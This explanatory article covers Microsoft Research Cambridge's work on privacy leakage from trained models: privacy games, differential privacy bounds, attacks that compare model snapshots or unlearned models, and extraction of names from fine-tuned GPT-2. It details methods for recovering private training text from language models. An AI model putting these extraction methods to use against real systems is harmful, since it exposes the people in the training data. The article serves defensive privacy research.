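# Microsoft Research Cambridge's research on privacy leakage from machine learning models

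## What counts as leakage from a trained model?

Privacy leakage from a machine learning model is the disclosure of information about its training data through the model itself. For example, if a company trains a text predictor on its customers' emails and releases only the predictor, a stranger who types the right opening words may still get back a phrase from one of those emails. Leakage also includes less literal disclosures, such as that a particular patient's record was in a hospital's dataset, or the proportion of women in that dataset. Since about 2019, researchers at Microsoft in Cambridge, UK, have worked on how to define these leaks, how to cause them, and how well private training methods protect against them.

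The group started as Confidential Computing, a team at Microsoft Research's Cambridge laboratory that designed secure systems for cloud customers. In November 2018, Boris Köpf joined the company from the IMDEA Software Institute and Andrew Paverd from Aalto University. The team has since moved into Azure Research. Microsoft's *Azure Research* (2019), a web page revised in October 2025, places it in the office of the chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and lists Köpf, Shruti Tople and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin as members. Paverd and Ahmed Salem now work at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which regularly works with the team. Its academic partners include Inria in France and the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL.

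Microsoft had a commercial reason for the work. Its blog post *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, about a joint initiative of research and product teams, describes a writing assistant that predicted the end of a sentence from the text so far, the recipient and the subject line. Such a model can memorise individual training examples and reproduce them for another user.

### What a language model gives out

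Such an assistant runs on a language model, which processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software uses those probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. After "My flight leaves at", a model might give "six" a probability of 0.08 and "purple" almost none. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that come next in the training text. Memorisation is a risk because training does this in the same way whether those tokens reflect English grammar or spell out a customer's booking reference.

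Companies usually fine-tune a public model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on the company's own smaller dataset, which is often private.

Perplexity is a single number that measures how well a model predicts a text. It is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual token, averaging over the text, and exponentiating the result. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a choice among twenty equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means a better fit, and a very low perplexity on an odd, specific sentence is a hint that the sentence was in the training data.

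How much an attacker can learn from a model depends on their access to it. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, as with a cloud service, but cannot see the weights. Some black-box services return a probability for each candidate, while others reveal less, returning only the top suggestion, as autocomplete does. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its weights, as does anyone whose phone stores a predictive keyboard. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that works when the weights are exposed works in both settings.

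### Differential privacy

The best-known formal protection is differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It is a property of the training procedure and not of any one finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

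Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 1, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one dataset as under the other, apart from the slack δ, which practitioners set to a tiny value such as 0.00001. At ε = 0 with no slack, the data would have no influence on the model, so the model would be useless.

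The standard way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of records and computes each record's gradient (the direction in which that record would move the weights). It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. Shortening the gradients limits each record's influence on the weights, and the noise masks the influence that remains. A separate calculation, called accounting, gives the total ε over all the steps.

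### The membership game

The DP inequality doesn't specify what an attacker wants to find out, already knows or can see, and researchers have disagreed about what it implies in practice. Papers on attacks described attackers in detail, but each did so slightly differently. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) set out to bring these descriptions into one notation in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, where "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge". The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. Two of its eight authors, David Evans and Anshuman Suri, were at the University of Virginia.

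Their instrument is the privacy game, a format from cryptography. A challenger runs a precisely specified experiment that contains a secret, and an attacker tries to guess the secret. The running example is membership inference, in a version due to Yeom and colleagues:

1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population. They form the training set.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and hides the result.
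3. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
5. The attacker receives the model and the picked record, along with the training algorithm, the number n and a description of the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

The record is drawn from the same distribution whether the coin lands heads or tails, so an attacker who ignores the model guesses right half the time. Any accuracy above that must come from the model.

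Advantage puts a number on the excess. If the attacker is right with probability P, and would be right with probability G without the model, then

advantage = (P − G) / (1 − G)

In the coin game, G is 1/2 and the formula becomes 2P − 1, so an attacker who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. For a secret with ten equally likely values, G is 0.1, and an attacker needs to be right only 55% of the time to have the same advantage. Judged by raw success rate, the first attacker would look better. If an attribute has only one possible value, every attacker is right 100% of the time but learns nothing.

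Salem and colleagues acknowledge that advantage is an average, so it can be low even when a few records are fully exposed. If an attacker knows the answer with certainty for one record in a hundred and guesses at random for the rest, the advantage is 0.01, which looks negligible, but the people behind those few records have no privacy left. Some researchers therefore prefer to report how many members an attacker can identify with almost no false positives.

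The choice of target record matters just as much. If the record is drawn at random, as in the game above, the game measures average risk. If the experimenter fixes one record in advance, it measures the risk to that record alone. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) uses this kind of game, keeping the same target over many rounds, to study how leakage varies between records. If the attacker picks the target, the game measures the worst case. A sensible attacker would pick an outlier, such as a record that a classifier would get wrong unless it had trained on it. A model can do well on the average test and badly on the worst-case one, so a claim that it "resists membership inference" means little unless it specifies how the target was chosen.

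Smaller choices can also invalidate a game. In some published versions, the record drawn on tails is always from outside the training set, which can let an attacker do well without looking at the model. Suppose one value makes up half the population and thousands of rare values share the other half. The common value is almost certain to be in the training set, so it almost never appears on tails. An attacker who answers "member" whenever it appears gets an advantage of nearly 0.5.

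### Four other things an attacker may want

Salem and colleagues found four further goals in the literature. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record and tries to work out the rest, such as a diagnosis. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a statistical fact about the data as a whole, such as the share of one ethnic group or the test environment that produced a set of malware samples. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover an entire training record. In the distinguishing game, the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one record and tries to tell which one the challenger used. This game restates the definition of DP as a contest.

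Model inversion is similar to attribute inference, but its target comes from the general population and need not have been in the training data. If a model shows that people with a certain job tend to have a certain illness, it exposes people in that job who never contributed a record. The paper considers it debatable whether this is a privacy violation. An owner who is concerned only about the training set can ignore model inversion.

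### When safety from one attack means safety from another

Writing the five games in one notation makes it possible to prove how they relate. The proofs use reductions, which show that anyone who can win game B could use the same ability to win game A. A model that withstands A must therefore withstand B, though the guarantee can be weaker because a reduction can lose some of the attacker's advantage. If it preserves only a fraction c of the advantage, a bound of p on the advantage in A gives a bound of p/c in B.

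Take a model on which nobody can get an advantage above 0.05 at membership inference. Nobody can then exceed 0.05 at attribute inference either, as Yeom and colleagues proved. Given a complete record, cover up the sensitive attribute, let the attribute attacker guess it, and answer "member" if the guess is right. Advantage at attribute inference is the hit rate on training records minus the hit rate on fresh ones, so the two advantages come out equal. (It also follows that an attribute which anyone could guess from general knowledge does not count as leakage.)

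A cap on attribute inference gives a much weaker cap on membership inference. An attacker who wants to infer an attribute with m possible values can guess one at random, complete the record with it, and run a membership attack on the result. The guess is right only one time in m, so the attacker's advantage is the membership attack's advantage divided by m. A cap of 0.05 on attribute inference therefore gives a cap of 0.05 × m on membership inference. That is 0.1 for a yes-or-no attribute and 0.5 for one with ten values. With twenty or more values, the cap gives no protection.

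Much the same group later found this asymmetry in DP-SGD itself. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) derived limits on each attack directly from the training settings, without first computing ε, and found DP-SGD considerably safer against attribute inference than against membership inference. They give the example of a census, where everyone knows that you took part but your race or age may be sensitive. An organisation that has to hide only the attribute could add less noise and keep a more accurate model. The calculation assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate state of the model during training. Cherubin and colleagues report that they tried and failed to get tighter limits for the more realistic attacker who sees only the final weights.

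Between some games no reduction exists, which is proved by giving a counterexample. The most surprising counterexample shows that a model can resist membership inference and still allow reconstruction, even though rebuilding a record would seem to reveal that it was in the data. Salem and colleagues consider a deliberately crude "model" in which each record is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and training adds up the bits. A membership attacker who sees the total and one bit has an advantage of at most 1/√n for n records, or 0.01 for 10,000 records. But the attacker in the usual reconstruction game already knows every record except one, and can always recover the missing bit by subtracting the known bits from the total.

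So the separation comes more from what the two attackers know than from their goals. Salem and colleagues also prove that if the membership attacker knows all the other records too, and has to decide between two candidates for the last one, resistance to membership inference implies resistance to reconstruction of that record. A low score on an average-case membership test is therefore poor evidence that a model resists a well-informed insider.

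Property inference has no reduction to or from any of the other games, and DP does not prevent it. The adding-up model shows why. Adding enough random noise to the total to hide any single bit makes the procedure differentially private, but the noise required does not grow with the dataset. With 10,000 records, noise with a standard deviation of 10 is enough for a strong guarantee (ε of about 0.5 at δ = 0.00001), yet it blurs the estimated share of ones by only a tenth of a percentage point. An attacker can therefore still tell whether that share is 30% or 60%. This follows from DP's purpose, which is to protect individual records while letting a model learn about the dataset as a whole. A firm whose customer mix is a trade secret should not expect DP to protect it.

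### What ε buys

Where reductions do exist, a DP guarantee carries over. The tightest bound that Salem and colleagues knew of, from a paper by Humphries and colleagues, limits the distinguishing attacker:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With δ = 0 and ε = 1 this is 1.718/3.718, or 0.46. With ε = 4 it is 53.6/55.6, or 0.96.

| ε (δ = 0) | Highest possible advantage | Highest share of right guesses |
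|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

The same upper limit applies to membership and attribute inference, where attackers have less information. The paper's corresponding theorem for reconstruction constrains only attackers who succeed at least half the time.

The undated Microsoft post describes a policy under which training could consume at most ε = 4 from any one party over six months. At that level, the formula alone rules out almost nothing. However, it gives an upper bound for an attacker who chooses the entire dataset, and known attacks have often fallen well short of that bound. Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate ε from an attack's success.

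In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual methods for converting ε into risk are overly pessimistic and inconsistent with one another. Their alternative uses the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and misses rather than a single (ε, δ) pair, and it gives bounds of the same form for several attacks.

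Reported values of ε can also look better than they are because "differ in one record" has two meanings. One dataset may have an extra record, or both may have the same size with one record swapped for another. The distinguishing game in *SoK* uses the swap. Most DP software reports ε for the extra record, which is the right comparison for hiding membership. The swap is the right comparison when an attacker knows that you are in the data and wants to learn your diagnosis. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Membership* that the general rule for converting an extra-record ε to a swap ε doubles it. By the table, a reported ε of 1 could then mean a ceiling of 0.76 on the advantage instead of 0.46, although exact accounting for DP-SGD gives a tighter bound than the doubling rule.

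They also checked whether the difference shows up in real training. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier with DP-SGD on 500 pictures, 2,500 times, half the time with a chosen picture and half with a replacement designed to be easy to tell apart from it. When each training step used a large share of the data, the measured leakage exceeded the ε that standard software would report, and the leakage measured with their strongest attack came close to the ε computed for swaps. For a small network trained from scratch, doctored input records no longer pushed the measured leakage above the standard ε, and only direct tampering with the gradients did. The difference therefore does appear in real training, but how much of it an attacker can exploit depends on the training set-up.

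### A case of mistaken membership

Salem and colleagues end their proofs by showing how their notation helps analyse a membership game that Humphries and colleagues had proposed for data whose records resemble one another. The challenger picks two of several populations, such as the patients of two hospitals, and trains a model on patients from one. The "member" comes from the training set and the "nonmember" from the other hospital. An attacker can do well by recognising which hospital supplied the data, without knowing anything about any individual.

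Salem and colleagues separate the two effects with a halfway game in which the "member" is a fresh patient from the training hospital. The original game and the halfway game differ only in whether that patient comes from the training set, so telling them apart is membership inference. In the halfway game, the attacker can exploit only the difference between the hospitals, which is property inference. The attacker's advantage in the original game is at most the best membership advantage within one population plus the best property advantage between two. DP limits only the membership part of that sum, so a high score in such an experiment is not evidence that DP has failed.

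Salem and colleagues do not think there is a single official game. They recommend that users assemble one to fit their own threat, as members of the group later did for names and addresses in text. Games can also describe attacks on releases other than models. *DeSIA* (2025) uses them for attacks on published aggregate statistics. To move from attribute inference to membership inference, it stops randomising the sensitive attribute and instead randomises whether the target is in the data. Salem and colleagues also think games could help privacy managers and auditors, who have to decide whether a training pipeline complies with regulations or contracts and currently piece together attack results, formal guarantees and loosely worded official guidance.

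Privacy games are a poor fit for federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. A privacy game is a program that runs one step after another, but in federated learning several parties may act at the same time. Cryptographers had the same difficulty with protocols among many parties and turned to process calculi, which are formal languages for concurrent systems. Salem and colleagues leave open whether process calculi would work for machine learning.

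## What do two versions of a language model reveal?

In the membership game, the attacker gets one finished model. But when a company retrains a released model on newer text and releases the result, anyone who kept the first version can compare the two. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) showed that this comparison can recover phrases from text used to train only one of the versions. They call each version a snapshot.

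Their attacker has black-box access to both snapshots, sees the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and needs no knowledge of the training data. The attack is therefore a reconstruction attack on one model that uses the other as extra information.

An attacker can get two snapshots of a model in several ordinary ways. The maker of a phone keyboard may retrain its model on recent messages to keep up with news and slang, and both versions end up on people's phones. A firm may also fine-tune a public model on its own emails. Any employee who can query the firm's model then has access to both snapshots, because the public model is free to download.

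The third case is deletion. Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data, and the company may have to retrain its model without their messages. Only the old model learned from those messages, so comparing it with the new one can reveal information about the person who asked. The company can rarely recall every copy of the old model, because some users are slow to update and others may have saved the file. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore ask whether deletion is always in the user's interest. They ran no separate deletion experiment, but their retraining results also apply to deletion, because the same two models are compared whether the text is added or removed.

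### Scoring a phrase

The attack looks for phrases that one snapshot finds much more probable than the other. Write M for the model without the extra text and M′ for the model with it. The differential score of a phrase t₁…tₙ adds up the increase in probability of each token, given the tokens before it:

DS = Σ [M′(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁)]

The relative differential score divides each increase by the token's old probability before adding. Take an invented three-token phrase, "Heron merger postponed":

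| Token | Probability in M | Probability in M′ | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4 |
| merger | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 29 |
| postponed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 8 |
| Total | | | 1.42 | 41 |

No token can add more than 1 to the plain score, so a three-token phrase can't exceed 3. The relative score has no such limit and gives more weight to tokens that used to be very unlikely. Two models trained from different random starting weights differ slightly in all their predictions, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the relative score is less affected by that noise.

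A score is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers also define a phrase's differential rank, which is the number of phrases of the same length with a higher score. The phrase with rank 0 is the most exposed. Computing the rank exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives 10²⁰ possible five-token phrases.

They use beam search instead. The search starts from single tokens, extends each kept phrase with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps only the best. In a typical run with a 10,000-token vocabulary, it kept 5,000 phrases of two tokens, then 2,500 of three, and so on. To avoid getting many variants of one phrase, they sometimes split the starting tokens into groups and searched each group separately. The search misses phrases with low-scoring beginnings because it drops them before reaching the tokens that would raise their scores.

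### Planted phrases

The researchers measured leakage under controlled conditions by planting canaries, artificial phrases that don't occur in the original data. Each canary was grammatical and five tokens long, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". The researchers trained one model without the canary and another with several copies of it, then checked whether the search found the canary.

The models were small even for 2020. Three were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The researchers trained one each on the Penn Treebank (about 900,000 tokens), Reddit comments (20 million) and Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles (103 million). The fourth was a four-layer transformer, the design behind today's language models, which they also trained on the Reddit comments.

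In most combinations the search put the canary first among all the phrases it found. These are the differential scores for the recurrent network on Reddit:

| Words in the canary | 5 copies | 50 copies | 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare | 2.83 | 3.91 | 3.96 |
| Rare first, common last | 0.42 | 3.66 | 3.98 |
| Mixed | 0.23 | 3.04 | 3.92 |
| Common first, rare last | 0.74 | 1.59 | 2.89 |

The theoretical maximum is 5, but the first token has no context and its probability hardly changes, so 4 is close to the limit in practice. Five copies of a canary made of rare words, roughly one token in a million, were enough to expose it. A few new examples change a model's predictions much more for rare words than for common ones. Canaries that began with common words were the hardest to expose, partly because the search tends to discard them early. The results for the transformer were similar.

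The next experiment tested whether a company could hide private text among a large amount of harmless new text. With 50 copies of the mixed canary and a model retrained from scratch, the score stayed between 3.03 and 3.04, whether the update added no other text or as much as the original dataset contained. Continued training, which trains the existing model on only the new text, leaked slightly more, with scores from 3.25 to 3.56.

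### Real conversations

Canaries are convenient but artificial. For a more realistic test, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared a model trained on Reddit with one trained on Reddit plus the messages of an internet newsgroup. Their search required no prompt or knowledge of what the new data was about. For a hockey newsgroup, it produced phrases such as "National Hockey League champions", from which an attacker would immediately know the subject.

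It is less clear whether the attacker would learn any facts. For a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics, one high-scoring phrase, "Center for Policy Research", appears 93 times in the messages, often in email signatures. Another, "Arab governments invaded Turkey", appears nowhere in them. The search had assembled it from fragments, and an attacker without the data could not tell whether a phrase was copied or assembled.

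An attacker who already knows a little of the text can extract much more. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurs six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit data. When the attacker supplied only the word "Turkey", comparing the two models returned the full phrase as the second result. With the same prompt, searching the updated model alone did not return the phrase in the top 10,000 results. It reached the top 100 only when the attacker supplied "Turkey searched an".

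That phrase was the easiest of the four they tried. Without any prompt, the search missed it, although its score would have put it eighth on the list. "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurs three times, ranked first only after the attacker had typed four of its five words. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which occurs twice, still ranked third after the attacker had typed all but the last word. Common words such as "the" made the phrases harder to find because they score about the same in both models.

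The researchers stopped training each model as soon as it no longer improved on held-out text, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to be the cause of the leakage. They argue instead that comparing two models amplifies differences too small to notice in either one.

### Defences that cost too much, and two that may not

Adding public text worked no better as a defence for real messages than for canaries. When the researchers continued training on the newsgroup alone, "Little resistance was offered" (12 occurrences) had a relative score of 215. Adding public text equal to a fifth of the original dataset lowered that score to 3.3. With the same addition, "Center for Policy Research" scored 122, higher than under full retraining. A company can't know in advance which of its users' sentences will keep a high score.

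Differential privacy stopped the attack. On the Penn Treebank, with 50 copies of a canary made of rare words, DP training at ε = 5 cut the score from 3.94 to 0.00045. But the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from about 23% to 11.89%. At that accuracy, the model predicted little more than the most common word of each type, so it is unsurprising that it did not reveal the canary. Loosening the privacy budget to ε = 111 raised accuracy only to 13.34%.

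Even then, the canary was still faintly detectable. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues ranked all 100 million possible two-token phrases, and at ε = 5 the canary's first two tokens were still in the top tenth. The formal guarantee was weak here too, because it covers only one sequence. For 50 copies of a phrase, ε grows fiftyfold, to 250. Whatever the algorithm, a guarantee strong enough to hide an entire update would keep the new model from being much more useful than the old one.

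Two less demanding measures looked promising. One is to train the model on more public text after the private text and release only the final version. This cut the score of the mixed canary from 3.27 to 0.26, as long as nobody obtained the intermediate version. The other is to show only the top k tokens of the updated model, as autocomplete does anyway. The smaller k was, the less the extracted phrases resembled the private text. On a phone, this requires secure hardware that hides the full probabilities from the owner.

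### Larger models since 2020

The central finding has held up on models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are many times larger than the 2020 models but probably much smaller than today's leading commercial systems. Most of the new evidence on recovering text comes from studies of unlearning, as researchers now call removing data from a trained model.

At Carnegie Mellon University, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested the most thorough kind, in which the company repeats the fine-tuning without the deleted records. Their attacker knows the first half of a deleted passage and generates the rest by starting from the new model's predictions and pushing them towards the old model's, and beyond. On BBC news articles, this is how often each method recovered the second half in full:

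| Models the attacker used | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Deletion therefore works well against an attacker who never had the old model, but it increases the leak to one who did. For the larger model, most of that leak existed before anyone asked for a deletion. Wu and colleagues also retried two of the 2020 defences and got similar results. Unrelated text amounting to ten times the deleted data barely reduced the leak, and enough random noise to cancel the attacker's gain left a model hardly better than one with no fine-tuning.

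Retraining is expensive, so many companies prefer to adjust the existing model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted text. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack on this method that doesn't require the text's opening words. The attack first compares the numbers that each model stores for every token in its vocabulary. Those numbers change for tokens involved in the unlearning, which gives the attacker a short list of words. The attack then assembles sentences from the list, favouring those that are probable under the old model and have become much less probable under the new one.

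When eight news passages at a time were removed from Llama-2-7B, *TRACE* recovered about 94% of them in full, compared with 37.5% for the same search guided by the old model alone. With 128 passages removed, it still recovered 74%. The attack works best when the attacker has the model's weights. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, it recovered 76% with the weights and 55% with only the probabilities. Success also depended heavily on how many times the original model was trained on the data. Full retraining greatly reduced the leak, although the attack still recovered a small fraction of the removed text word for word.

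Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, compared 21 attacks and defences for unlearning and found the defences generally fragile. Model editing, which rewrites single facts directly in the weights, can also leak information. According to *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), the change in the weights reveals what the editor altered.

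For fine-tuned public models, recent work has concentrated on membership inference. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggested that their score might also work for this, but did not test it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its public base only at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. If the correct token has still gained probability, the text was probably in the training data. On news text with Llama-2-7B, this method identified 46.7% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, compared with 15.8% of members for the best earlier method.

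The share of members that can be identified depends heavily on how the company fine-tunes the model. On another news dataset, Ilić and colleagues identified 99% of members when fine-tuning had changed all of Llama-2-7B's weights. They identified 17.6% with LoRA, a method that uses less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) report lower rates, averaging 14.6% over eleven datasets, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack. They also noticed that the tokens with the largest gains are poor evidence of membership, because they are mostly words typical of the whole dataset and gain just as much in texts the model was not trained on. This would explain why the 2020 search was good at finding the topic of a newsgroup but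 much less reliable on its actual sentences.

The topic of fine-tuning data is still easy to find in newer models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) identified it in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters by comparing their internal states on random web text before and after fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed that trace. But *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which needs only the models' output scores, could still identify the topic when there was twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. An attacker with both sets of weights can also assemble a substitute dataset from public web pages, as *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) showed. A news classifier trained on the selected pages reached 80% accuracy,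 compared with 65% for random pages. None of these results exposes a private record, but the topic of a company's fine-tuning data may itself be confidential.

### Keeping the records out

Members of the Microsoft group later proposed a different approach. In *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023), Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues argue that a model should never learn from a confidential document that some of its users are not allowed to read. Their example is a language model assistant that helps several colleagues write a shared text when only some of them know about a secret project.

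Each document carries a label listing the people who may read it. For a group of users U, let D_U be the documents that every member of the group may read. The system f satisfies non-interference if, for every query x, every set of outputs S and any two document collections D and D′,

D_U = D′_U implies Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

Documents the group cannot access have no effect on the answer. For those documents, this is as strict as differential privacy with ε = 0. The system stays useful because it can freely use everything the group is allowed to see.

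One way to achieve this is to fine-tune a separate model for every group of users, but ten users can form 1,023 groups. Wutschitz and colleagues prefer retrieval. The model is trained only on public data, and for each query the system looks up relevant passages in the permitted documents and adds them to the prompt. If someone loses access to a document or its owner deletes it, the system stops retrieving it and the model stays the same, so there is no second snapshot to compare.

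They tested how useful this is by having GPT-3 predict the abstracts of scientific articles, using authorship as a proxy for access rights. Given the first tenth of an abstract, GPT-3 alone had a perplexity of 10.9 (lower is better) on one collection of journal articles. Fine-tuning it on all the articles, with no privacy protection, gave 10.6, while retrieval from other papers by the same authors gave 9.7. On a second collection, the figures were 12.6, 13.9 and 10.6. Fine-tuning made the model worse there, so it was a weak baseline, but retrieval also beat GPT-3 alone on both collections.

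The guarantee depends on correct labels, because a document with the wrong access list leaks to everyone on that list. An attacker who shares a doctored file with a victim can also influence the answers the victim gets. A keyboard that has to learn new slang from millions of private conversations can't use retrieval in this form, because almost none of those messages are open to all of its users.

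## How much personal information can be drawn from a fine-tuned model?

A company that has to train on private text has two main protections. It can scrub the text, using automatic tools to find and mask names, addresses and other personally identifiable information (PII) before training, or it can train with differential privacy. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) measured how much PII still leaks under each. Nils Lukas, of the University of Waterloo, did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft, where his five co-authors worked.

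### Who sent it and whom it is about

DP hides who contributed a record, but not necessarily whom the record is about. Suppose five people in an office each send an email that mentions Jane Doe's cancer, and their employer trains a model on everyone's mail with a DP guarantee that covers one email. Deleting any one of the five barely changes the model, because the other four still mention the diagnosis. The guarantee therefore holds for every sender, but the model may still learn the diagnosis from the five emails together and reveal it to a stranger, even if Jane Doe sent none of them.

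The employer could extend the guarantee to all five emails, but ε grows with the number of copies, as it did for the repeated canaries. It would rise from 8 to 40, and a guarantee that weak rules out practically no leakage. Keeping ε at 8 for all five would take much more noise, and the employer rarely knows in advance which secrets several people share. Lukas and colleagues accept that most sensitive facts are known to only a few people, so protecting contributors often protects the subjects too, and their experiments test how far that holds.

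### Three attackers

The paper defines three attacks, which differ in what the attacker knows. All three need only black-box access, provided the attacker can see the model's full output probabilities.

| Attack | What the attacker has besides the model | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No training text | List as much PII from the training data as possible |
| Reconstruction | A training sentence with the PII masked | Fill in one of the gaps |
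| Inference | The same sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one | Pick the right candidate |

Extraction yields names without their context. This is still harmful if the training data consists of notes on cancer patients, because a name's presence in the data reveals that person's illness. Reconstruction and inference link a name to a particular statement.

To test extraction, Lukas and colleagues had each model write 15,000 passages from an empty prompt, about four million tokens in all, and ran a tagger over the text to pick out the names. They measured recall, the share of names in the training data that turned up in the output, and precision, the share of names in the output that came from the training data. To check on one person, a model's owner can generate a smaller sample, replace the names in it with that person's name, and average the probabilities the model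 gives that name. This estimate tracked the observed leaks, though it missed some names that did leak.

An earlier reconstruction attack, called TAB after the autocomplete key, gives the model the text before the gap and takes the name it generates next. In a sentence such as "The court heard that ____, who owned the bakery in Graz, had fled", the useful information comes after the gap, so TAB doesn't use it. Lukas and colleagues first fill any other gaps with a public language model. They then generate 64 candidates with the fine-tuned model, insert each one into the full sentence and choose the version with the lowest perplexity. If the model has learned the original sentence, it gives the words about the bakery a higher probability when they follow the right name. The inference attack skips the generation step and ranks candidates that the attacker already has.

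### Court cases, emails and reviews

The researchers attacked fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on three datasets: about 118,000 passages from European Court of Human Rights cases, more than 120,000 emails that a US regulator had made public from the energy company Enron, and about 79,000 Yelp reviews of doctors, dentists and other health services. They compared models with no defence, with scrubbing, with DP at ε = 8 and with both. The scrubber combined two taggers and masked 21 kinds of information, from names to sums of money. The main results are for people's names.

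OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on a large amount of web text, so it can produce a celebrity's name without being trained on the private data. To exclude such cases, Lukas and colleagues generated 13 million tokens from the public model and ignored every name that appeared in them. For reconstruction and inference, they dropped each example that the public model got right. These exclusions can also discard real leaks. If the private data mentions the conviction of an Ohio man named Jim Carrey, his name doesn't count as a leak, because the public model can produce the actor's name.

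### What leaked

These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, on the court cases:

| | No defence | DP (ε = 8) | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Extraction: precision | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction: recall | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference among 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
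| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random training sentence a higher score than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guesswork.

Without a defence, the attacker's list contained almost a quarter of the names, and 30% of its entries were real. In a shorter list, taken after 500,000 tokens, half the entries were real. With differential privacy, the list contained only 3% of the names, along with about thirty times as many false ones.

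Differential privacy (DP) left more leakage for the inference attacker, who was right 8% of the time when choosing from 100 candidates. A random pick would be right 1% of the time, so the attacker's advantage was about 0.07, compared with 0.70 for the undefended model. With 500 candidates, the attacker was right 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random pick.

The membership figures show that protecting the people named in the data is different from protecting the people who contributed it. Scrubbing removed the names, but an attacker could still tell fairly well which sentences were in the training data. DP reduced membership inference to guesswork, but the model still leaked some names. Using both stopped every attack in the table, at the same perplexity as scrubbing alone. Part of the loss in quality comes from losing the names, since the undefended model's perplexity also rose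 to 14 when the researchers masked the PII in its output.

The protection from differential privacy (DP) varied with the data. On the Yelp reviews, DP only halved the recall for extracting names, from 13.6% to 6.5%, although most of those names are first names, which rarely identify anyone by themselves. The DP model trained on Enron emails leaked no real phone numbers, but it did leak some email addresses of similar length, which typically resemble their owners' names.

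### Repetition and size

Names leaked roughly in proportion to how often they appeared in the training data. A name that appeared only once could leak from an undefended model, but the researchers never saw this happen with differential privacy.

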